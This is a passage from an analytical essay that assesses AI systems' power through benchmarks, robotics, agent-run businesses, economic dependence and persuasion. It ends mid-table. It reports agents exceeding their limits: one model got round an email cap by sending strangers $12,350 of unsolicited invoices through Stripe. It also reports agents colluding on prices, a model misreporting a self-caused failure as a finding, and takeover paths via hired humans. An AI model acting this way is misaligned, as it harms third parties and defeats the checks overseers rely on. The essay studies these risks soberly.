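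The exam doesn't show that models are less reliable than people. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong, so failures are more common than in everyday use. The human volunteers got 91% of the original questions right. If they did equally well on the other versions, and their mistakes were independent, they would get all four versions right about 68% of the time with one attempt at each. GPT-6.2 Astra got all four right on four attempts in a row 92% of the time.

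Consistency matters more to an AI system's power when a single failure can ruin the task. An agent that must complete 100 steps in a row, with a 98% chance of success at each and no way to correct errors, will finish about 13% of the time. An agent that has to hide what it is doing also needs consistency, because one mistake may expose it. But a system looking for a flaw in a company's software, or for a proof, can fail hundreds of times with little consequence and needs to succeed only once. For such tasks, the best result in many tries is a better guide to the system's power, which consistency scores would understate.

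*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a theory of human intelligence to list ten abilities to test, all given equal weight: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, storing long-term memories, retrieving them, vision, hearing and speed. GPT-5 did well on several of these but scored zero for storing long-term memories. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) also lists ten faculties, but it includes learning, metacognition (knowing what one knows), executive functions such as planning, and social cognition as separate items. This list is more useful for judging power, because *A Definition of AGI* puts planning and the understanding of other minds under on-the-spot reasoning, so a system that lacked both would lose at most a tenth of its score.

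### Planning, people and AI research

Long-range planning, strategic reasoning about people and the ability to do AI research could add a lot to an AI system's power, while getting better at recognizing coffee mugs would add little for most systems. Researchers measure some of these three abilities better than others.

The time horizon is the closest we have to a measure of long-range planning. METR's example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes new problems and the agent has to keep track of what it has already tried. This requires planning, but someone else has set the goal and the task is self-contained. Building a business or winning an election takes months, and other people react to the plan along the way. The office shop was closer to that kind of test, but it is only one case.

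The scores give even less evidence about strategic reasoning about people. Only 12 of the 544 prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* concern implied meaning, sarcasm or the intent behind a remark, and none involves a conversation. METR says that its tasks, unlike most jobs, don't require interacting with other people. Persuasion experiments measure whether people change their minds, but a system might achieve this without understanding them very well. An assessor should probably treat this ability as unknown rather than low.

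AI research gets far more attention, because a system good at it could help to build successors that are better at everything else. The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave METR access to internal data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI doing AI research is probably responsible for most of the acceleration. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves AI.)

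There are three reasons for caution about the size of the effect. Outsiders cannot check it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) also reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI was the cause. Finally, the public part of the case relies heavily on an index of benchmark scores, and Lewis's objection applies fully to a claim that progress on an index has doubled in speed. None of this makes the acceleration unlikely. METR based its view on much more than the index, and it says that the material it could publish includes its highest-level conclusions about risk.

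In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the later Claude Fable 5, and gave everyone eight hours to speed up the same model-training program. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast. Because assignment was random, it is hard to attribute the difference to anything but the model. But this was a small pilot on a single task where progress is easy to measure, and progress in much research is harder to measure.

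Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR (2026) evaluated Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and found it substantially improved on tasks with checkable answers, but thought it unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research. Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the organisation's own work. None of them, including the two models at the top of Epoch's capabilities index, met the standard it expects of an employee.

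Data from inside AI companies suggest the same gap. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with figures that OpenAI and Google published about how their staff use AI. For the same models, at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google's, which would put the horizons on real work at only about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. Part of the difference may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, which benchmarks leave out. But METR has found that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests on it, so Naam is probably right that horizons are shorter on real work, if not about exactly how much shorter.

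The gap alone does not support Naam's conclusion that forecasts of imminent superintelligence are badly off, because a model can fail at most of what a research job involves and still speed the job up a great deal. If it does the checkable parts quickly and cheaply, people can spend their time on the rest. Asking those people how much faster they have become is not a good way to measure the speedup. METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey used in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the survey was little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way the questions were framed.

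## Physical action

A language model produces only text and other data, so it can change the physical world only through something that turns its output into movement, such as a robot arm, a factory's control software, a drone or a paid worker.

### Robots

*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), by the group Grid Robotics, describes three ways for a general-purpose model to run a robot. The model can call ready-made skills, such as grasping a cup, and leave the details to other software. It can choose the movements by sending target positions for the robot's hand. Or it can write a program that makes several movements before the model observes the scene again. In each case a faster controller keeps the robot stable, because the model is too slow to maintain balance. The model also has to check the result, since a grasping skill may signal success while the cup is still on the shelf.

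General models have only recently become any good at directly choosing a robot's movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 42 tasks with simulated robot arms. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 22.5% of 2,100 attempts without special training for the tasks. The best of 40 models built to control robots succeeded 19.3% of the time, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded 0.9% of the time. The comparison with the robot models slightly favours Astra, which received written task descriptions that they did not.

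Astra did best when the hard part was understanding the task. In 60% of attempts, it arranged blocks to make the largest possible number, while no robot model succeeded more than 5% of the time. But it built a tower of blocks in 2% of attempts, compared with 79% for the best robot model, and once knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. It succeeded 4% of the time on tasks that require precision.

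Newer models do much better on another set of simulated tasks. *RoboUniverse-10K* (2026) reports success rates of 54.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 76.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 85.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. Seven of the 11 models tested scored 10% or less, so not every good language model can do this yet. GPT-6 Astra's very different scores on the two benchmarks show how much results depend on the choice of tasks, so 85.8% is not an estimate of the share of household chores that a robot could do.

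Results on real robots are lower, though they come from few trials. In a pilot study for *VICTR* (2026), GPT-6 Astra put a square on a peg in one of five attempts and never completed a sorting task. Success rates also fall in unfamiliar conditions. The *RhinoVLA Technical Report* (2026) describes a robot-control model that put objects in the right bins 58% of the time with the robot and workspace used to collect its training data, but only 24% of the time when the robot, workspace or object placement changed. Its success rate at folding towels fell from 67% to 43%.

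### Humanoid robots in use

Counterpoint Research (2026), a market research firm, estimates that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoid robots worldwide in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. More than 60% went to entertainment, data collection and research. Manufacturing received 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026) reports that more than 16,000 others shipped in the third quarter, and that robots serving the public in places like parks and shops accounted for most of the growth.

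Other counts differ on how the robots are used. TechNode (2026) reports first-half shipments of about 19,100, with more than 70% going to "industrial and commercial" uses. This may be a difference in definitions, since robots rented out as party entertainment are arguably commercial. The research firm IDC (2026) found that performances, education, data collection and guided tours made up more than 85% of deployments, which fits Counterpoint's breakdown better. Plans to use humanoids for physical labor are still modest. The logistics company GXO aims to put up to 1,000 in its warehouses over four years, but this depends on successful trials (Robotics & Automation News, *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots*, 2026).

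### Equipment, factories, vehicles and weapons

An AI system can act physically without a robot if software already controls the equipment it would use. It needs a connection and either permission to send commands or a way to get in without permission. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that software already influences transport, industry and essential services. The main limit is that the equipment can only do what it was built to do. For example, an AI system that controls a building's heating can make the building cold, but it can't turn a valve that has no motor.

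AI models can also act physically through automated laboratories and factories. A model picks an experiment or a production setting, machines carry it out, and the results go back to the model. People still have to do whatever the machines cannot, such as bringing supplies and fixing breakdowns. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate between Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra mentions almost fully automated factories where someone still picks things up and puts them down. Lee thinks it is often cheapest to have a simple fixed robot do 90% of a task and a person carry the box of parts to it.

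There are already many machines that an AI system could in principle direct. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate how many of each kind manufacturers made in 2025 and how fast production has been growing:

| Machine | Made in 2025 | Production doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
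| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | 33 million | 3.5 years |

These figures are a poor measure of how much physical power AI has today, because most of the wheeled robots are vacuum cleaners and many drones have a human pilot. The drones still matter more than the humanoids for safety, because destroying something usually takes less dexterity than doing useful work. A drone carrying explosives only has to reach its target. Drones are also easier to make. Production of the small, camera-guided drones used in Ukraine began in artisan workshops and grew to over 2 million a year.

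Self-driving cars need much higher reliability. Lee recalls that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. Waymo's cars now work, but he expects it to take years before most taxis are driverless, because the company needs factories and regulatory approval.

### People who carry out instructions

An AI system can also ask a person to do a physical task. It needs a way to contact people, usually some money, and a way to check the work. The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI systems hire people. According to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*, people list their skills and hourly rates, and receive cryptocurrency when they finish a job. Nearly 600,000 people had registered. Semafor reports that the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting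 pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. An agent helping to run a convention noticed that beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

The market is probably much smaller than the registrations suggest. There were over fifty registered people for every ad, and signing up takes little effort. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), a reporter describes earning nothing. The number of ads also doesn't show how many came from agents on their own initiative. The company's profile at its investor, Y Combinator, mentions collecting data for robotics firms and an "AI-managed laundromat", but describes the laundromat as an operational experiment.

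Still, the beer delivery is an important example because the agent got the use of human hands, which are far better than any robot's, without needing robotics. In Dahl's sense, it also had power over the courier, who would presumably not have brought the beer otherwise. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no legal system recognises an AI agent that hires someone as a person, and that nobody wrote contract or labour law with such an employer in mind.

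An AI agent that relies on people to act for it is limited because they can refuse, ask questions or do the job badly. They also work at human speed, so an agent that can write a thousand emails in a minute may still wait an hour for someone to run an errand.

### Why physical action lags behind reasoning

Cotra and Lee disagree about whether the bigger problem with humanoid robots is their brains or their bodies. Cotra thinks it is their brains. Lee emphasises the human hand, which has many touch sensors and can move very precisely, and the human body's ability to work for decades without going back to a factory for repairs.

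There is evidence for both. In *Learning from Physical Experience* (2026), GPT-6 Astra succeeded in only 2 of 36 attempts at tasks like picking up a key or standing up a bottle. It succeeded in 19 when it had a memory, and in 23 with the paper's full method for learning from its own physical experience. This large gain came from changing what the model knew, which supports Cotra. But *WorldSketch* (2026) classified 18 of the same model's failures at kitchen tasks, and most appear to be problems with the robot's body. In six cases the robot's fingers slipped off a small part or could not get into it. In three there was nothing within reach to hold, and in two the object was wider than the gripper. Only two failures came from choosing the wrong spot, such as pressing the lid of a coffee machine instead of its start button. As models improve, robot hands may therefore account for a larger share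 of the remaining failures.

The AI models that control robots lack training data. Language models learned from the enormous amount of text people had already written, but there is no similar record of how hard to squeeze a potato chip. In the debate, the interviewer Clara Collier cites the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argues that we don't really have the sensors to collect such data for human dexterity. Other kinds of sensors might work, just as self-driving cars supplement cameras with lidar. Showing a model how to do a task doesn't easily make up for the missing data. Zhang and colleagues found that a single demonstration did not improve Astra's overall results, and *VICTR* found little benefit either. Practice seems more promising, though not for every task. Astra never managed to fold a towel or sweep up trash, even with the full learning method. RhinoVLA can fold towels, so at least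 some robots are physically capable of it.

Physical mistakes are also harder to undo. A software agent can usually rerun a failed test, but a robot can't undo dropping a glass. Some actions that Zhang and colleagues tried on real hardware damaged the equipment. Even stopping an action takes care. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* says that before a robot starts a conflicting action, the software must confirm that the old one has stopped and that the body is in a suitable position. The chance of failure also grows with the length of a job, as it does for software agents. If failures are independent and can't be corrected, a robot that succeeds at 85.8% of tasks would complete ten in a row only about 22% of the time.

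Even if all these problems were solved, manufacturing would limit how quickly robots could spread. A company can copy a model in hours or less, but Denain and Rivière estimate that a new robot factory takes at least 6 to 9 months to build in China and usually two years or more elsewhere. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and its joints. Current supply would support about 500,000 humanoids a year. If robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think that production of 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030 would be clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million plausible. They assume that people run the expansion, and they mostly leave out the possibility of robots building robots, which could make it faster.

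So the gap would close fastest with better hands, models that learn from practice, and enough robots in use to provide that practice. This deployment may already be under way, since data collection is one of the main uses of humanoids today.

### Material self-sufficiency

A system could be very good at physical action and still depend on people for its existence. It runs on chips that people make, in buildings that people maintain, with electricity from power plants that people operate.

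Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest data centre, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026, counting only the computing hardware. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Microsoft is building a data centre in Wisconsin that should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true values. It also finds that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. This growth makes AI more capable, but for now it also means people have more hardware to maintain.

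In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) proposes marking the end of this dependence as the point when a population of AI systems could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. If everyone died of a plague, the systems would have to keep the power plants running, repair whatever broke, mine quartz and turn it into new chips. She thinks this will more likely than not be possible within ten years. Lee puts the chance at under 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

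Part of their disagreement is about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, leaving behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent system could work out the rest by trial and error. Lee doubts that automating the workers would make chip factories run much faster, so the profits may be smaller than Cotra expects. Cotra also thinks that superintelligent systems might skip robots entirely and develop tiny self-replicating machines based partly on biology. Lee suspects that such a radically different technology could take decades.

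They disagree less about how quickly working robots could multiply. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues from data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. At that rate, the number of robots would grow from one million to one billion in about ten years. Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a working prototype to between 100 million and one billion good robots. The larger question is when there will be a prototype that is cheap, durable and easy to repair. Lee has been too optimistic about simpler machines before. Six years ago he wrote that sidewalk delivery robots seemed about to be everywhere, and they still aren't.

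Self-sufficiency is also a matter of degree. Cotra suggests tracking how many people it takes to sustain the existing AI systems, and guesses that the figure today is tens of millions. Even without robots, AI could reduce that number by instructing unskilled workers through earpieces, so that fewer specialists are needed. Lee agrees that this could happen a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he doubts that a few thousand people would ever be enough, because workers would still be needed in many different places, for example to fix a stuck machine at a mine in Chile or to climb a telephone pole.

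### Does a dangerous system need a body?

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a body is only one way to affect the world, alongside software, organisations and people. They are responding to the claim that AI is not a worry because it has no body. Even a chatbot with no tools can cause physical damage if someone follows its bad advice. Semafor notes that AI safety activists have long warned that an AI could use people more deliberately, by paying them to do what it can't do itself.

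The beer delivery shows that an agent can hire someone, but it is weak evidence for the rest of this warning because the courier had no reason to refuse. An agent trying to obtain something dangerous, such as viral DNA, would have to find willing helpers or hide the purpose from the people it hired. It might divide the job so that no worker saw enough to become suspicious, but that would take more planning and more people, any of whom might notice something odd. The objection is therefore wrong as a general claim, although needing human help does make some harms harder to cause.

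AI's dependence on people protects us most against extinction. Cotra thinks AI systems would probably have to be self-sufficient to drive humanity extinct, since until then they need people to keep the power on. This dependence does not protect us from smaller disasters, from a system that misjudges how much it needs us, or from a person who uses AI to cause mass death and doesn't care whether the AI survives. It also protects us less as AI comes to need fewer people. Tens of millions of workers would be hard to coerce or recruit. If AI needed only hundreds or thousands, Cotra warns, a small group of coerced people or willing defectors could make a takeover much more plausible.

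## Economic leverage

AI systems depend on people for chips and electricity, but people can also come to depend on AI systems. Economic leverage is easy to confuse with usefulness, so it helps to distinguish between the value of the work a system can do, the resources it controls, and how much losing it would harm other people.

Suppose a translation agency earns $1 million a year by selling an AI system's translations and pays $100,000 a year to run the system. The system's work is worth $900,000 a year to the agency, but the agency's owner keeps all of that money and the system, which has no bank account, controls none of it. If a rival system would do the same work for $120,000 a year, and switching would cost $30,000, losing the current system would cost the agency $50,000 in the first year. If the only alternative were human translators at $800,000 a year, the loss would be $700,000,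 so the agency would depend on the system fourteen times as much for the same work.

### The value of the work

Two benchmarks that test AI on the kind of work people are paid to do give very different results. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote tasks based on their jobs, such as preparing a price quote for a buyer of medical equipment. Expert judges compare the model's work with a professional's and choose the better one or call it a tie. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, report that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had the best score in February 2026, winning or tying on 74% of tasks. Newer models would probably do better, but EconoTimes reports that OpenAI published no GDPval score for GPT-6 Astra.

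Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, instead used 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do, such as making a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. The score is the share of projects on which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. Less than a year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1%.)

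Brand and Burnham also describe a third benchmark, APEX-Agents, which hides the relevant documents among unrelated files.

| Benchmark | Kind of work | Average human time | Best score, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Mostly research and writing | 7 hours | 74% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting and corporate law | 2 hours | 30% |
| Remote Labor Index | Video, 3D models, audio, design | 29 hours | 4% |

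GPT-5.2 scored 71% on GDPval but 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, probably mainly because the two benchmarks require different kinds of output. A GDPval task usually ends in a document, while most of the index's freelance projects require specialist software and good visual or auditory judgment. On one project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but its 3D model of the room was malformed. Scoring doesn't explain the gap, because people compare the AI's work with a professional's on both benchmarks. Project length doesn't seem to explain it either, since the Center for AI Safety found that models did no worse on the index's longer projects than on its shorter ones.

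That sort of failure is expensive to catch. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that put GPT-5.5's success rate at 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human judges. A low success rate also makes the successes less valuable. The 240 projects were worth $144,000, or $600 each on average, so Fable 5's 38 or so successes would be worth about $23,000 if they were of average value. The testers allowed up to $150 of computing per project, or $36,000 for all 240. Actual spending was probably lower, but someone who could not predict which projects would succeed might still lose money, even before paying people to check the results.

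*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a similar result for Epoch AI's own work. The best models met 65% of the requirements Epoch sets for its employees, but a manager would have rejected every task or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then reported this as a finding about the models it was testing. Epoch dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right first time, and now partly automates that step in its daily work.

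A task's economic value to an automated business can jump when quality passes the point where nobody needs to redo the work, even if quality improves smoothly. Some evidence suggests that quality does improve smoothly. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to rate AI's performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks, and collected over 60,000 ratings. They found mostly broad and continuous improvement, and little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow areas.

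No benchmark covers all paid work, so results depend heavily on the choice of tasks. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) argue in *GDPx* against choosing tasks by their share of GDP, because they expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come from a few fields like chip design and quantitative trading. The best model scores 12% on their benchmark of such fields. If they are right, GDPval's 74% mostly measures performance on work that will matter less to AI revenue. All the tests in the table also use self-contained tasks with fixed instructions. Brand and Burnham therefore expect high scores to mean that workers delegate more, not that AI replaces whole jobs.

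### Running a business

A system that does valuable work for someone else may still be bad at managing its own money. The best evidence comes from experiments in which agents run businesses.

The shop in Anthropic's office lost money under Claude Sonnet 3.7, but Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared in its second phase. Newer models helped, but so did ordinary business procedures. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. A second agent acting as chief executive was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but it tripled the number of refunds and approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment of customers as it refused.

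The agents were still easy to mislead. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months in advance until an employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids it. The shopkeeper also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, told Fortune (2026) that he no longer thinks humans could do much better at running the vending machine. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible for a small shop with regular customers and people to stock the shelves. It is less plausible when customers are hostile. Reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* talked an agent running a similar machine into giving away its whole inventory (Slashdot, *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store*, 2026).

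Simulations allow more runs and fairer comparisons. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year and negotiates with suppliers who may be adversarial. The main score is an average over five runs. Andon Labs has also made models compete with each other. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. The models could email each other and began coordinating prices once they learned that their machines would compete on the same street. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it.

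Results with real customers are much worse. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses of their own design. Each business had $1,000 and 77 hours, and no human was allowed to help run it. All 15 lost money. Together they made 12 sales worth $826 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

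GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 per business, because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. It turned away paying customers because it read a rule about delivery times too literally. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, including same-day funeral programmes and energy reports for builders, but spent so much on advertising that it lost an average of $203. About 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements led to a purchase, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business. The ranking is therefore a poor guide to which model is best at business. The experiment also lasted only three days, and most human founders with $1,000 would probably lose money in that time too. It shows that these models can set up a business and sell things to strangers, but gives little evidence of whether they could make a profit in a year.

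Those agents had to follow rules, including a ban on unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a test with almost no rules. Seven models each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as they could. They sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 sent strangers 50 invoices, totalling $12,350, for work that nobody had ordered. It had reached its limit on outgoing emails, and it wrote in its reasoning that the payment company Stripe emails invoices to customers itself, which would get round the limit. The experimenters stopped the run and cancelled the invoices. If three or four recipients of the larger invoices had paid, the agent could have made more than the $300 it started with.

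Agents also run at least two physical businesses. Andon Labs gave an agent called Luna $100,000 to open a shop in San Francisco. By September 2026, about five months later, it had $60,000 left, according to an SFGate report quoted by Slashdot, and its revenue was far below the cost of running the model. A similar agent, Mona, runs a café in Stockholm. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café records fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the model costs at least as much to run as the café takes in.

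An agent that can't cover its own computing costs needs someone to keep paying for it, so none of these agents could yet accumulate wealth on its own. This is only weak reassurance, because an agent's control of resources currently depends more on what its owners give it than on how good it is at business. People gave Luna its $100,000, and a company could give a much larger budget to an agent that is much worse at running a shop.

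### Payments and ownership

How much money an agent really controls depends on how it pays. In the second phase of Project Vend, the agent could send customers payment links but could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. In Make Me a Million-Bench, each business had a US bank account, a debit card and a Stripe account. Luna told Sherwood News that it uses Stripe for payments, Square for the shop's kiosk and Gusto for staff matters, while Andon Labs handles all the computing. In an intermediate arrangement, a customer approves a type of purchase in advance. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in 2025, does this with a digitally signed "mandate" that sets out what the agent may buy. Cryptocurrency needs no bank, since anyone or anything with a wallet's secret key can spend what is in it.

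A reasonable measure of an agent's control over money is the most it could commit before anyone could stop it. For an agent with a debit card, that is roughly the account balance. For the office shopkeeper, it was zero for purchases, but the agent could still lose money by setting prices too low. The measure leaves out money an agent might take in. Qwen 3.8 had a $300 account but billed strangers for forty times as much.

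None of these arrangements makes the agent an owner. As JURIST pointed out about agents that hire people, no legal system recognises them as persons, so they cannot own property or be parties to a contract. They can still make contracts for others. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every US state has adopted, software agents can form a contract between the people or companies that use them, even if no person has looked at the terms.

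This restricts agents less than one might expect, because a company can own property and its owners can let an agent run the company. Andon Labs has opened up Pion, the platform behind its experiments, so that other people can hand a business over to agents with access to email, phones and banking. The agent decides how to use the inventory and bank account that the company owns.

Legal ownership matters most when there is a dispute. The owner can close the account, a bank can freeze it, and the agent has no standing to object in court. Cryptocurrency is a partial exception, because an agent that held the only copy of a key would control the coins whoever legally owned them, though it would still need people willing to accept them.

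### Dependence

A system can have leverage without controlling any money if other people would lose a lot by switching it off. Herrera (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, draws on studies of infrastructure to describe how this happens. A technology becomes infrastructure when others organise their work around it, when they need access to it to take part in some activity, and when replacing it would cause serious disruption. Herrera's argument is conceptual and does not measure any of this, but the cost of losing a system can be written simply:

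D = (N₀ − N₁) + S

N₀ is the user's annual gain from the system after paying for it, N₁ is the same for the best alternative, and S is the one-time cost of switching. For the translation agency with a rival system available, N₀ is $900,000, N₁ is $880,000 and S is $30,000, so D is $50,000 in the first year.

Suppose the agency's system starts making translation errors that cost $200,000 a year. The owner will replace it if that costs $50,000, but will put up with the errors if replacing it would cost $700,000. In the second case, the system keeps running only because replacing it is too expensive, even if it has no goals and has made no threats or demands. The same applies to safety risks, so D matters to anyone whose safety plan relies on being able to switch a system off.

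D can also grow while the system stays the same. S rises as a company redesigns its procedures around the system and connects other software to it. N₁ falls if the people who used to do the work leave or lose the skill. A company can keep D down by regularly testing a replacement and having some staff continue to practice the work, but both cost money, which the company may resent spending while everything is working.

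Measurements of D for a single AI system are hard to find, but consumer surplus gives a rough estimate for generative AI as a whole. Consumer surplus is what a product is worth to its users beyond what they pay, so it is roughly what they would lose if the product vanished and nothing replaced it. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the consumer surplus from generative AI in the United States at $172 billion a year by early 2026, or about $500 per resident. That suggests substantial dependence on the technology, even without counting businesses. Dependence on any one chatbot must be far lower, since someone who loses access to one can usually open another within minutes. Being able to switch offers less protection if the alternatives run on the same underlying model or in the same data centre, because they could then all fail together.

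Luna's shop is a small example of control without dependence. The agent has tens of thousands of dollars and manages the staff, but one clerk sometimes ignores its requests and said it was "almost like I'm running the store". When a reporter tried to buy a soda, the clerk had to send him to a telephone to buy it from Luna, which took longer than paying the clerk would have. Removing Luna might well save the shop money, which would make D negative. The translation system, by contrast, has no money but possibly a great deal of leverage.

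### AI companies and AI systems

Revenue at the leading AI companies grew at historically fast rates in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. This is evidence that AI systems do valuable work, but it doesn't measure the systems' own economic power, because the money belongs to the companies, and executives and investors decide how to spend it. Companies also hold most of the leverage that comes from customers' dependence on AI. If a customer can't do without a model, its developer can raise the price or withdraw the model, but the model itself can't do either.

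One development that would blur this line is approval becoming a formality. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that when Luna recommended dismissing a clerk who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, people reviewed the decision and carried it out. SFGate's reporter described the human role in Luna's decisions as rubber-stamping. Both descriptions could be accurate, and counting how often the reviewers say no would help show whether their approval is a formality. If a developer let its models draw up budgets and its managers approved nearly all of them, the models would in practice control some of the company's money.

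A developer might also come to depend on its own product. If one model brought in most of a company's revenue, the company would have a strong reason to keep it running after finding something wrong with it. D would then be high for the only people able to withdraw the model everywhere. AI agents might also influence prices. In Andon Labs' simulation, agents tried to agree on a minimum price, though no business owner had chosen to fix prices. Any extra profit would have gone to the owners, and customers in a real market would have paid more.

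The clearest change would be legal. If a country let AI systems own assets, or enforced a trust whose managers had to follow a system's instructions, the system's developer or owner could no longer simply take back the system's money.

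## Political and social influence

An AI system that owns nothing can still have political power if people believe what it tells them or let it decide for them. Political scientists often divide political power into three "faces". *The Age of Pre-emptive Power* (Tumin and Edelmann, 2025) traces these to different theorists. Robert Dahl studied who wins when people openly disagree about a decision. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added control of the agenda, the set of issues that come up for a decision. Steven Lukes added the shaping of perceptions and wants, so that people see an arrangement as natural and never think to challenge it.

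Suppose a town is considering a new road. An AI system could win the decision by persuading councillors to vote for it. The system could control the agenda by leaving complaints about the road out of its summaries of residents' letters. It could also shape what residents want if years of its advice left them unable to imagine a town without heavy traffic.

### Persuasion against human experts

The best evidence that AI can win arguments is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). In three of its four experiments, paid participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the researchers didn't tell participants which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about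 a non-political topic.

The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The persuaders also included 19 canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had previously held a median of about 10,000 conversations.

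| Persuader | Shift in agreement compared with the control group |
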